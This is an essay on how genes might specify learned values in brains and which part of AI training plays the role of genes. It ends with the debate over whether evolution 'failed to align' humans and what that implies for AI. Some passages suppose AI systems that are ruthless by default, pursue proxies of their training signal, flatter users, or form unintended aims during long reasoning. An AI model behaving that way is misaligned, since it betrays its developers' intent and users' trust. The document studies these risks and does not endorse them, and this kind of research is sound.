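Jacob Cannell, replying to Turner, argued that evolution has repeatedly solved the address problem through what he calls proxy matching. Genes build a detector for roughly the right thing. While a young animal is learning, the detector tends to be active at the same time as one particular learned circuit, and the brain uses this match to connect the two. The learned circuit gradually takes over from the detector. The detector can be much cruder than the circuit it finds, as long as it matches that circuit better than it matches any other during the critical period.

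Imprinting is the best-understood case. A newly hatched chick has an inborn detector for something like a large moving object that stays nearby. In nature, that object is almost always a parent. The chick's brain learns what that particular bird looks like, and the chick then follows its parent and ignores other large moving objects. If a person or a glider is nearby instead during the critical period, the chick may imprint on that. The chicks in Wood's laboratory grew attached to virtual objects for the same reason.

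A chick with a precise inborn concept of a parent would not make this mistake. Cannell sees similar mistakes in people. Those who grow up together tend not to find each other attractive, while close relatives raised apart lack the usual inhibition. One would expect both if people had an inborn rule for using childhood familiarity as a sign of kinship. He also suggests that jealousy develops in two stages. Attraction first directs attention to a particular person, and the brain then uses cues such as gaze, smiles and laughter to learn when that person is attracted to somebody else.

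Turner was not persuaded. A chick can see a large moving object, so genes could already specify how to detect one. When another commenter suggested rough proxies for concepts such as being scammed, Turner asked what exactly the proxy could be. The question is fair, since being cheated has no characteristic look or sound.

The same commenter pointed out that imprinting could work in two ways. The detector might reward the chick for staying close to its parent, and the chick might then form a concept of the parent because the concept helps it earn the reward. Alternatively, the detector might work as a label, connecting the concept itself to the parts of the brain that make decisions. Genes reach the concept only in the second case. Switching off the detector after imprinting might help to tell the two apart. A chick that follows for the reward should gradually stop, while a chick whose concept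 is connected directly to those parts of the brain should keep following.

### Older controls in the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Turner's argument overlooks what evolution had built before the cortex. Organisms were finding food and avoiding danger long before that, some of them without any neurons, so genes already had ways to specify goals. When the newer learning areas evolved, they received signals from these older systems about the state of the body, such as hunger. Much of what the newer areas learn is how to predict those signals, and Kulveit argues that their concepts are therefore tied to the older systems from the start. Genes can set a target for the signal, such as "not hungry", and the learned part of the brain works out that keeping the fridge full helps meet it.

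Kulveit says anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, because the thought alone sets off the body's fear response. He thinks evolution could establish sexual desire and love of family fairly easily by the same means.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits and that genes might access more than he had supposed, but he knew of no evidence that they can access abstract concepts. The example of the imagined attacker isn't such evidence, because an adult could have learned to fear weapons from films and warnings. Turner also didn't see how bodily signals would help with love of family, although he considered family one of the easier cases because relatives are usually close enough to see.

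Turner's argument emphasises signals from the outside world. Kulveit's reply adds internal signals such as hunger, which also arrive at predictable places in the brain. A hunger signal already summarises a lot of processing, and a learned concept that predicts it is connected to something genes can specify.

### Stored examples

Another commenter suggested that genes could pick out a concept by example. In a deliberately silly version, the genome stores ten pictures of trees. Once the brain has matured, some mechanism shows it the pictures and looks for the neuron that responds most strongly. At a kilobyte each, the pictures would use about 0.001% of the genome's capacity. They would only have to distinguish the tree neuron from all the others, not define what counts as a tree.

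The commenter thought even death could work this way. It follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves the person who died unable to do anything. Cultures disagree about ghosts, but they all recognise that the dead have less influence than the living. An inborn fear of death would need only that shared idea.

Turner objected that many of these clues are also learned concepts, so they have the same address problem. Pope, the other originator of shard theory, pointed out that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If the aversion were inborn, he argued, it should appear as soon as they grasp the concept. He also thought no special aversion was needed, because dying would prevent people from getting almost everything else they want. As a comparison, he said he would hate his arm to turn into a balloon animal, though evolution did not prepare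 him for that. The commenter accepted that fear of death might come from other fears, but thought some of those could be tied to genes in the same way.

Genes could build a detector for a few revealing situations. When one of these occurs in real life, the brain only has to note which neurons are active at the time. This avoids the weak point of the stored pictures, the need for a mechanism that shows them to the brain and searches billions of neurons for a response.

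In these exchanges, Turner and Pope agreed that genes can influence learned concepts through the senses, and Turner expected evolution to have found indirect ways of guiding people towards useful values. He also accepted that a detector for abstract thoughts was possible in principle, but he did not accept that evolution had built many of them.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about words. Ngo objected that "inaccessible" was too strong, because what one person calls a roundabout method another might call direct specification. If a few inborn reactions lead nearly everyone to care about status, it is reasonable to say that genes make people care about status, even if no gene-built circuit detects it. The mechanism still matters because it determines when the result will go wrong, as when a chick follows a glider.

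### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes has the most detailed proposal for how a small genome could use real situations to give a brain its values. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains the idea in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth, but gradually learns to model the world, make plans and predict how they will turn out. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its largely inborn circuits supply reflexes, drives and the rewards that train the learning subsystem. In *Book review*, which covers Gareth Leng's book about the hypothalamus, Byrnes estimates that the hypothalamus and brainstem make up about 4% of the human brain's volume.

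The steering subsystem also has its own senses. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, can detect movement, threats and faces without the cortex. It works before a baby has learned what a face is, and later in life it can set off a reaction before the cortex has finished processing the scene. A mouse's escape from an expanding dark disk is one such reaction.

On this view, people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things. Their learning subsystems are built in much the same way.

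### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Marblestone gave an example in Patel's December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Suppose something small and dark skitters towards a child. Her superior colliculus detects it, and neurons in her hypothalamus make her flinch. The flinch is unpleasant, so she learns to avoid whatever led to it. This lesson is narrow, because the inborn circuit responds only to small, dark, fast-moving things.

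Meanwhile, another part of her brain, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch. It receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem, and it strengthens its connections to those that were active just before she flinched. Byrnes calls a predictor like this a Thought Assessor. A simple learning rule for it would be

change in connection strength = η × (actual flinch − predicted flinch) × activity of the input neuron,

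where a flinch counts as 1 and no flinch as 0. Suppose that η is 0.3 and that the child's "spider" neurons are fully active each time. The first spider raises the strength of their connection from 0 to 0.3, the second raises it to 0.51, and by the fifth it is 0.83. If the first spider was in the kitchen, the "kitchen" neurons gain some strength too, but they lose it again over many visits without a spider.

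The "spider" neurons are also active when the child hears the word, reads a book about spiders or walks into a shed that probably contains some. Any of these experiences can now activate the predictor, and the steering subsystem can respond to the prediction much as it would to a real spider. If a friend tells her there is a spider on her back, she flinches, although she has no inborn circuit for interpreting the sentence.

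This avoids the address problem. Genes need to specify the flinch neurons and the predictor, which can be in the same place in everyone. Learning then finds the "spider" neurons wherever they have formed. In a child born blind, they might have formed from touch and conversation, and the predictor could find them just as well.

The simple rule leaves a difficulty. Suppose the child hears the word "spider" a hundred times and no spider appears. If only real spiders can confirm the prediction, the predictor should soon stop responding to the word. If a flinch caused by the prediction also counts as confirmation, the prediction keeps confirming itself and the fear never fades. Real fears can fade, though often slowly, so a working model needs a rule for when the steering subsystem should rely on a prediction.

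### From spiders to social standing

Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions such as crying and getting goosebumps. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He suggests that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in a play fight. Experimenters have found such circuits by tickling rats, according to Asterisk. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo. As a child grows up, the predictor could learn to connect the same reaction with more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, which might be why adults laugh at jokes and when they are nervous.

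Social standing would work in a similar way. Marblestone told Patel he could imagine feeling ashamed if a famous AI researcher heard him describe the researcher's theory badly on the podcast. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for podcasts, but if the steering subsystem reacts to crude signs of status and friendliness, predictors can learn which concepts go with those reactions. The neurons that matter for social standing are then the ones that help predict those reactions.

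The crude signs of status are much less clear than those of a spider. Marblestone says people have inborn heuristics for status but doesn't specify them. Until somebody does, Turner's question about proxies applies here too.

A crude inborn cue can sometimes lead a learner to a concept that genes did not specify. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model of how babies learn to recognise hands and follow another person's gaze. It starts with an inborn detector for events in which one object makes another move. The mover is usually a hand, so these events teach the baby what hands look like. People tend to look at their hands when using them, so a baby that can find faces and hands can learn to tell where someone is looking. Other researchers think this in turn helps children learn what people are paying attention to. None of this shows how babies learn about status.

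Byrnes addresses harder cases, such as being insulted, in a paper on human social instincts. The brain learns to represent insults as some pattern of activity, and that pattern must trigger the right inborn reaction. Byrnes proposes a mechanism that combines visual cues in the superior colliculus with learning in the amygdala. He adds that the brainstem can seize a person's attention and change how fast the brain learns. Attention would help because the predictor can learn the right connection only if the relevant concept is active at the right moment.

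Byrnes calls his answer a sketch, and the details are difficult. For example, if a friend starts talking to get your attention, a subsystem that understands no words must somehow detect that she is talking to you. One reader who raised this problem wondered whether the sound of her voice might be enough, or the fact that nobody was speaking a moment earlier.

### A few thousand lines

In *Book review*, Byrnes also guesses that describing the inborn circuitry of the human hypothalamus reasonably completely would take "maybe a few thousand lines" of pseudocode, and certainly not millions. Pseudocode is an outline of a program written for people to read. He compares the hypothalamus to the part of a company's software that applies the tax rules, which consists of many specific instructions that no general principle could replace.

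At 50 characters a line, 5,000 lines would take

5,000 × 50 × 8 = 2 × 10⁶ bits, or 250 kilobytes.

This is about 0.03% of the human genome's capacity. Even a million lines would take up only a fifteenth of it.

Anatomy gives another rough indication of size. In 2019, a team led by Larry Swanson divided the hypothalamus into 65 regions on each side of the brain and found 7,982 of the 16,770 possible connections between them. Recording whether each possible connection exists would take about 2 kilobytes. But this leaves out the specialised groups of neurons within each region, which Byrnes considers more important than the regions themselves.

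Byrnes has low confidence in his estimate, and it doesn't include the brainstem. Pseudocode also leaves out biological detail. "If hungry, seek food" is one short line, but genes have to build the cells that measure hunger and connect them to the right places. The DNA required could be many times more than the estimate implies and still fit easily in the genome. Patel told Marblestone that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little space. If so, much of what evolution discovered about how to live could be stored as rewards instead of as wiring for the cortex.

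### Evidence from real brains

Some of the best evidence for the two subsystems comes from counting types of neuron. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews several recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify cells by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons but fairly few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far more types, many of them rare.

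We would expect this if inborn rules were concentrated in the steering subsystem. To wire particular neurons together without learning, genes must specify which ones, and Marblestone argues that they most likely do so through distinct cell types. A learning area can work with repeated copies of the same circuit.

This evidence is limited because the brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing, so it would need many specialised neurons even if Byrnes were wrong about how people acquire values. Byrnes also influenced the interpretation of the cell counts, though the counts themselves are independent of him. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the division into subsystems and thank him for help with the writing.

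Stimulation experiments bear more directly on values. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. In people, electrical stimulation in or near the midbrain and hypothalamus has caused despair, shame and, in one report, extreme generosity. So a complex social emotion can start from an area that Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem. But an electrode activates that area directly, so these experiments don't explain how the thought of an angry colleague reaches it.

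Fruit flies have something like a set of learned predictors. According to Asterisk, they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of the brain's learning centre. This would let a fly learn separately which smells predict food and which predict harm. The arrangement is similar to the one Byrnes proposes, though learning from smells is very different from learning about status.

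Songbirds show that a reward can depend on something an animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate. The young bird's genes can't contain that particular older bird's song, so its brain must be comparing its singing with a learned memory. This is the strongest evidence in this section that evolution can attach rewards to learned content, though a song is still something a bird can hear.

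None of these experiments traces an abstract social concept from the cortex, through a learned predictor, to an inborn reaction. Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", and Marblestone called it very speculative when talking to Patel. Researchers could test it by silencing a mouse's flinch neurons while the mouse learns that a sound comes before a threat, then letting the neurons work again. If Byrnes is right, the mouse should recognise the sound as a warning but not flinch at it, because the predictor never had a flinch to learn from. Nobody yet knows which neurons to silence for a similar test of human social instincts.

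### Designing rewards

In a February 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes said he had spent much of the previous year on how social instincts work and the last six months relating his findings to reward functions in reinforcement learning. He does little work on language models and was thinking mainly of future systems that learn more the way brains do. He expects such systems to be ruthless by default, but he thinks there must be some way to get kindness from this sort of learning, because human brains also learn from rewards and still produce people who care about their friends.

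An engineer who writes a reward function before training has much the same address problem as evolution. A reward for eating sugar is easy to write, because a simple sensor can detect sugar. No sensor detects human flourishing, and the AI's concept of it won't exist until training is under way. Unlike evolution, an engineer can pause training, look inside the network for the concept, and try to attach the reward to it.

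## Which part of AI training corresponds to genes

Comparing evolution to an engineer who writes a reward function assumes that the engineer's code plays the role of genes. Many AI researchers would reject that assumption, and some compare evolution to pretraining instead, which would make the trained weights the genes. The choice affects how much of an AI's values count as inborn, so it helps to specify what properties a counterpart of genes must have.

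### Five tests

A good counterpart of genes should pass five tests:

1. Each generation passes it on to the next.
2. An outer loop changes it between generations.
3. It is small beside what it builds.
4. It stays fixed while the individual learns.
5. It consists of general rules more than particular facts.

The list is only a way to compare the candidates here, not a standard from biology, and a different list might favour a different candidate. The answers also depend on what counts as a life. In the table, a life is one training run, except in the row for pretrained weights, where it is a round of fine-tuning or a conversation with a user after pretraining.

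| Candidate | Passed on? | Changed by an outer loop? | Small beside what it builds? | Fixed during a life? | Rules more than facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (architecture, learning rule, hyperparameters) | yes | yes, by engineers | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward function | yes | yes, by engineers | yes for a formula, often not for a network | usually | yes for a formula, partly for a network |
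| Random initial weights | rarely | rarely | only as a seed and a formula | no | neither |
| Pretrained weights | yes | yes, if pretraining counts as one | no | yes in a conversation, no in fine-tuning | both |
| Training data | often | yes, by developers | no | usually | mostly facts |

Code passes every test. Engineers copy most of it from one model to the next, revise it between runs, and leave it alone during a run. (The learning rate usually changes during training, but on a schedule the engineers wrote beforehand.) A reward function written as a formula is part of the code, so it passes them too. A reward function can also be a second network that predicts people's preferences. Such a network learned its many weights from examples, so it is more like a teacher than a gene.

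Random initial weights are a poor match for genes because engineers usually draw new ones for each model and keep only the rule for drawing them, which is a line of code. Training data is a poor match because it is much larger than the model it produces. The text for Llama 3 70B takes up terabytes, while the finished model takes up 140 gigabytes. Training data is more like the world an animal grows up in.

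Pretrained weights also fail on size, and they hold many facts. But the list leaves out an important function of genes, giving newborn animals skills. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy's example is a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth. If there were a sixth test for useful behaviour before any experience, pretrained weights would pass it, since a pretrained network can do a great deal before its first conversation. Code would fail, because a network fresh from the code has no such skills. Much of the disagreement arises because a genome is both a short recipe and a source of inborn skill, and no single part of AI training is both.

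### Code as the genome

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that code corresponds to genes. His example is an AI that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. The code for training and running the player corresponds to the human genome, training to a human lifetime, and the trained player to the way an adult thinks and acts. The engineers correspond to evolution, but unlike evolution they design things on purpose.

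Byrnes expected people to write the learning algorithm for human-level AI themselves. He was arguing against the forecast that they would get it from an automated search, without understanding the algorithm it found. Automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated to design by hand. A program that recognises trucks is a good example, because it has to capture many details of their shapes and colours, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run once on a supercomputer, which makes it impractical to try millions of them. Learning algorithms are also easier to design by hand, because they rest on a few simple principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again. Byrnes pointed out that people had invented all the well-known learning algorithms, while automated search had mostly tuned their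 settings.

Some evidence from genetics supports comparing code with a genome. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone notes that very few genes account for the differences between people and chimpanzees. He compares some of those differences to building a network with eight layers instead of six. Adding the layers barely lengthens the code, and a small genetic change could likewise produce a much bigger cortex.

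*Natural selection vs gradient descent* takes a similar view, based on what each process changes. Natural selection changes a brain's architecture, its starting connections and its learning rules. Gradient descent is a learning rule that engineers choose, and it changes the weights. It therefore corresponds to the learning inside a brain, although people often compare it with natural selection because both improve a score step by step.

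In a later note, Byrnes acknowledged a possible exception. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, in a sense learns things in its early layers and applies them in later ones, and an automated search produced that ability. Byrnes set this aside because he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for human-level AI. People who compare pretraining with evolution consider this kind of learning much more important.

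### Reward functions as the genome

Marblestone's view is close to Byrnes's, but he thinks AI researchers have neglected one part of the code, the loss function. They tend to like mathematically simple ones, such as predicting the next word. He suspects that the brain has many complicated loss functions, which differ between brain areas and switch on at different stages of development. Together they would act as a curriculum. In the first couple of years, for instance, a child has to be able to detect eye contact and communicate in words, and she can then learn from other people.

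His other reason, besides the limited space in the genome, is that human surroundings change a lot. Detailed knowledge built into the cortex might soon be out of date, whereas a reward for, say, paying attention to respected adults would be useful almost anywhere. Patel thought this might explain how evolution could resemble pretraining when so little information passes through the genome, a puzzle he had raised with several guests. The usual answer was that evolution had found good hyperparameters. Marblestone adds that it also found good rewards, which are just as compact.

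Marblestone calls this a hunch, and he accepts that architecture could carry useful assumptions too. Some researchers are trying to design vision systems with the built-in assumptions that objects have surfaces and can hide one another, hoping these systems will need less training.

For values, the reward function is probably the most important part of the code. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls architecture choices "values neutral" compared with data choices. He expects, without offering an experiment as evidence, that replacing Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, with a newer one called LION would barely affect how nice a language model turned out. If he is right, a language model has almost no value prior when pretraining begins. Its loss function rewards accurate prediction of whatever the text contains, kind or cruel, whereas a baby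 already finds some things pleasant and others painful.

### Pretraining as evolution

Zador suggested the name "supervised evolution" while trying to explain why networks need so much more data than children do. One system that answers questions about pictures had trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who received one label every second, day and night, would take almost four months to get that many, and most of what children see comes without labels. Zador argued that most of the data behind an animal's abilities come from its ancestors' lives. Quadrillions of individuals lived over hundreds of millions of years, and selection condensed the results into the genome, with number of offspring as the reward. A network that starts with random weights has no such ancestors, so its training data have to make up for them. That doesn't make the weights genes, and Zador didn't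 claim that it did.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar view of AI training in a conversation with Yudkowsky, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. He had asked whether an AI with the brain's structure and a child's experiences would learn not to steal, or only to avoid getting caught. He then realised he had been confusing two kinds of learning. In people, evolution and childhood learning happen at different times and by different methods, while in AI one method does both jobs in one step. If so, there may be no way to divide trained weights into an inherited part and a learned part.

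Karpathy goes further and calls pretraining "crappy evolution". He told Patel that nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but imitating text from the internet is a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. His early work at OpenAI supports this. He worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started from nothing, so it pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Later agents for this kind of work start from a language model and are far more capable.

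Patel objected that evolution gives animals an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a network the knowledge itself. Karpathy called this a fair challenge, but replied that pretraining does two things. The network picks up facts, and it also develops circuits for solving problems, including ones that let it learn from examples in a prompt. He thought the facts might even be a handicap, because models rely on them too much. He would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls a "cognitive core".

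That answers half of Patel's objection. If pretraining produces a way of learning, it does one of the things evolution did. But a large model can store far more information than a genome can, so pretraining is under much less pressure than evolution was to find general rules. A cognitive core would resemble a genome more than today's weights do, because it would be smaller and consist mainly of procedures. The experiments with small artificial genomes attempted something similar for much simpler networks.

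### A conversation as a lifetime

If pretraining corresponds to evolution, something else must correspond to learning within a lifetime. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman proposes in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt. For example, a user might list some invented words with their meanings and ask for a sentence that uses them. A good model can often write one, although its weights don't change.

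Buckman thinks this comparison explains several apparent differences between people and AI. Pretraining uses far more text than anyone could read, but evolution also drew on a vast amount of experience. Fine-tuning needs a large dataset to teach a skill that a person could learn from one explanation, but a model can also learn from one explanation in its prompt. Fine-tuning on one skill can ruin another, as can evolution. One of Buckman's readers gave the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe under water after they left the sea.

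He also points to a mathematical similarity. Under certain assumptions, selection shifts the average value of a trait in the direction that increases fitness. In its standard form for a single trait, the equation is

change in average trait = V × (slope of log average fitness with respect to the trait),

where V is the amount of heritable variation. Gradient descent follows the same pattern, with the learning rate in place of V and the loss, which it lowers, in place of fitness. The similarity is real, but it concerns only how something changes. Selection acts on traits such as the length of a burrow, and it can change them only through genes. Gradient descent acts on every weight in the network directly.

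The best argument for Buckman's view is that pretraining produces a learning method that no engineer wrote. Patel made a similar comparison in his conversation with Karpathy, saying that gradient descent gives rise to in-context learning much as evolution gave rise to brains that learn by some other process. Karpathy wasn't sure that in-context learning is so different from gradient descent. He recalled research that found something resembling gradient descent inside networks that had learned to fit a straight line to pairs of numbers in the prompt.

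Size is a problem for this view. Buckman himself notes that language models already have more weights than the human genome can account for, and that a new model knows far more than a baby. A reader replied that the useful core of a model is probably much smaller than the file. That may be true, but the comparison also fails on what the weights build. As Llama 3 70B reads a prompt, its temporary memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, it reaches

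100,000 × 320 kilobytes = 32 gigabytes,

which is less than a quarter of the size of the weights. The wiring of a human brain would take up hundreds of thousands of times as much space as the genome.

A conversation also leaves much less behind than a lifetime does. Karpathy compares the prompt to a person's working memory and the weights to a vague recollection of something read a year ago. By that comparison, a conversation is closer to a few minutes of concentration than to a lifetime. Someone working on a hard question learns things in the first half that she needs in the second, and Byrnes thought GPT-3 could not do this. Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning do something like this, but the results are lost when the conversation ends unless somebody saves them.

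AI training may fall somewhere between the biological categories. In 2026 Patel told Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about an objection that Patel attributed to the AI researcher Richard Sutton. The objection was that a system with the core of human learning shouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei replied that this was an interesting puzzle but probably didn't matter. He regards language models as blank slates in ways that people are not, and he places in-context learning somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning.

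Buckman's comparison implies that nearly all of an AI's values are inborn, including those it acquired in fine-tuning. That would be like counting a person's schooling and upbringing as part of their genes.

### A forecast based on the size of the genome

At least one forecast of AI progress used the genome to estimate how many weights a model would need. *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra made several estimates of the computing needed to train such a system, each based on a different comparison with biology. For one, she assumed the system would have about as many weights as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. Evolution had specified a general learner in that much space, so perhaps engineers could too.

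Developers made models more capable by adding weights and text, which proved easier than searching for a compact general learner. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and Llama 3 70B has 93 times as many weights as the human genome has bytes.

The genome estimate contributed only a small part of Cotra's overall forecast, which put human-level AI in about the 2050s. By 2022 she had revised her estimate to 2040. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her report with predicting the AI boom and recognising how much making models larger would achieve, but says its central date is no longer plausible.

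### Where every comparison breaks down

Even if code resembles a genome in what it contains, the process that changes it is very different. Engineers can read their code and work out what a change is likely to do before they make it, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they will help or harm the organism.

AI models also inherit in more ways than animals do. Developers often build a new version of a model from the weights of an old one, so the new version starts with what its predecessor learned. They also train models on text that earlier models wrote. In one method, called Constitutional AI, a model rewrites text and then trains on the result. Pope says this resembles human culture, through which each generation teaches the next some of what it has learned. If two models started from the same weights, one can even acquire the other's traits by training on text it wrote that seems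 unrelated to those traits. AI systems also help write the code for their successors, as if animals could edit their offspring's genes.

Asking where a particular tendency came from may be better than looking for one counterpart of genes. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. Developers could retrain it from new random weights with the same code and data. If it still flattered people, the tendency would probably come from the code or the data. If it stopped, something in the old weights may have been responsible. Developers could then change the data and keep the code to narrow down the source further.

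### Did evolution fail to align people?

The choice of what corresponds to genes matters most in a dispute about whether AI systems will want what their developers train them to want. Evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an individual's success at spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Few people have that as their goal. They want food, sex, friends and status, and many use contraception. If selecting for one goal produced minds with other goals, training an AI for one goal might also produce an AI with other goals.

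In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares expects a trained mind to care about things that happened to correlate with the training signal, in odd and specific ways. He compares this with what happened to humans under natural selection.

Pope thinks the comparison confuses two levels. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution changes genes, and genes set up the brain's learning process and its rewards.
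2. People then form their values during life, by learning from those rewards and from experience.
3. None of the rewards refers to genetic fitness, and evolution doesn't intervene when someone learns to want something that won't increase it.
4. It is therefore no surprise that people's values differ from genetic fitness.
5. AI training has no such gap, because gradient descent directly adjusts the network whose behaviour the developers care about.

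Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another. A person who grew up on the savannah 50,000 years ago and one who grows up in a city today have similar genes, but their brains learned from different experiences, so he considers them two separate training runs. To see how a trained system behaves in new surroundings, one would have to move the adult from the savannah to the city.

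In an interview on Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Pope said he thinks the brain learns mostly by predicting sensory input and to a lesser extent from rewards. He compared this to the way developers combine pretraining with reinforcement learning. He therefore considers human upbringing a better guide to AI than evolution is, though he adds in his essay that this is a very low bar.

Pope's main target was a prediction called the sharp left turn, in which AI systems suddenly become much more capable across many areas and existing methods of keeping them aligned stop working. People who expect this often point to how quickly humans pulled ahead of other animals. Pope explains that jump by how much learning evolution had been wasting. If a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes

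2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ updates,

while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the individual died. If culture saved even one part in 10,000, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. AI developers have no comparable reserve to unlock, because they already put most of their computing into training one large model instead of millions of short-lived small ones.

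This reasoning works best if a training run corresponds to a lifetime. If a conversation is the lifetime, there are two levels again, and a model could in principle develop aims during long reasoning that training never selected for. But a 100,000-token chain of reasoning has only about 100,000 steps, far fewer than a billion. Gradient descent can also act on the reasoning itself, making particular steps more or less likely, whereas evolution can't write what an animal has learned into its genes.

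Yudkowsky's conversation with Alexander took place before Pope's essay. He also thinks that evolution and gradient descent are very different, but he draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. For him the crucial difference is the size of the bottleneck. He assumes that 90% of the genome does nothing useful and that a tenth of the rest specifies how neurons connect, which leaves

750 megabytes × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 megabytes

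for everything inborn in human psychology. Selection had to build that slowly, out of parts that were already there. Empathy might be one result. If a brain predicts other people by pretending to be them, then a very simple extra circuit could make it feel some of what they feel. Yudkowsky expects gradient descent on an enormous network to produce something quite different.

He doesn't think a human-like upbringing would solve this. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but only because they have an inborn mechanism that responds to cold. An animal without the mechanism would just be cold. Similarly, a child who is punished for stealing may come to think that stealing is wrong because evolution prepared her to learn that lesson. Without that preparation, an AI might learn only to avoid getting caught.

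This is a serious objection to treating human childhood as a model for AI training. It is weaker against language models, because they learn from text written by people who had the inborn mechanisms. A language model could learn much of human morality by imitating that text, even if rewards and punishments alone would never have taught it. It might still not act on what it learned.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, defends the evolution analogy more directly. He argues that we would surely be more optimistic about AI if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with steady progress throughout, and if people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He concludes that what actually happened should make us at least somewhat less optimistic.

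Pope's rejoinder relies on Bayes' rule. Let G be the claim that some general feature of training and selection leads to sudden jumps of the human kind. Then

new odds of G = old odds × P(human history if G is true) / P(human history if G is false).

Suppose the odds of G start at 1 to 1. If human history was certain given G and had a 50% chance otherwise, the odds rise to 2 to 1. Pope thinks human history was nearly certain either way, because the two levels of evolution and the arrival of culture are enough to explain it. The odds would then stay at about 1 to 1.

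Mowshowitz is right that the evidence counts for something unless the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Pope's explanation is good, but he is explaining a single event after the fact, so near-certainty seems too strong. A modest update towards pessimism seems reasonable. Its size depends on how likely one thinks the human outcome would have been without a general tendency behind it.

Pope also objects to treating programmers as the counterpart of evolution, because programmers' reasons for choosing a learning rule are very different from the reasons evolution produced one. This makes Byrnes's comparison a poor basis for predicting engineers' mistakes, but doesn't undermine it as a description of where a learner's basic design is stored.

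Mowshowitz's other main point is stronger. He argues that if people's values depend so heavily on experience, an AI's values presumably depend on the details of its training. Developers change those details with every new model, so Pope's account doesn't reassure him much. Pope replied that alignment has to come from the training data and conditions because it has no other source. That is true, but it doesn't tell developers which data and conditions to choose.

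Others dispute that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that intelligence has hugely increased the number of humans, which is a success in evolutionary terms. If intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we might also expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, and we don't. However, Mowshowitz notes that far more people now belong to cultures that are very bad at reproducing, so the success may not last.

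In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about this dispute, the character Simplicia thinks that experience with AI already contradicts the pessimists, because developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get networks that do those tasks. Her examples concern behaviour, while Soares is worried about motives, and a network could do its task for reasons its developers never intended. Researchers can investigate this better with experiments that vary one part of training at a time than with human history, because they can repeat the experiments.

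## Training experiments on where a network's values come from

If a network's code or initial weights contain a value prior, changing them should change the values the network ends up with, even when the training data stay the same. Researchers can test this by training several networks on identical data and varying one factor, such as the architecture, the learning rule, a hyperparameter or the initial weights. They can also keep the code the same and change the data.

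Nobody has a good way to measure a network's values as a whole, so experimenters measure specific behaviours, such as which harmful requests a model refuses, which animal it names as its favourite, or which of two actions it picks in a hypothetical dilemma.

### Biases before training

*Neural Redshift* (2024) studied the inductive bias of networks with random weights by measuring the complexity of the functions they compute. Its measures included how rapidly the output rises and falls as the input changes and how well the function compresses. Networks with common architectures mostly computed simple functions, and untrained transformers produced low-complexity sequences.

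The bias toward simple functions depends on a few common components, such as the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks that use ReLUs keep this bias regardless of how many layers they have or how large their weights are. By changing such components, the researchers could weaken or remove the bias, which helped networks learn more complicated functions, such as arithmetic with remainders.

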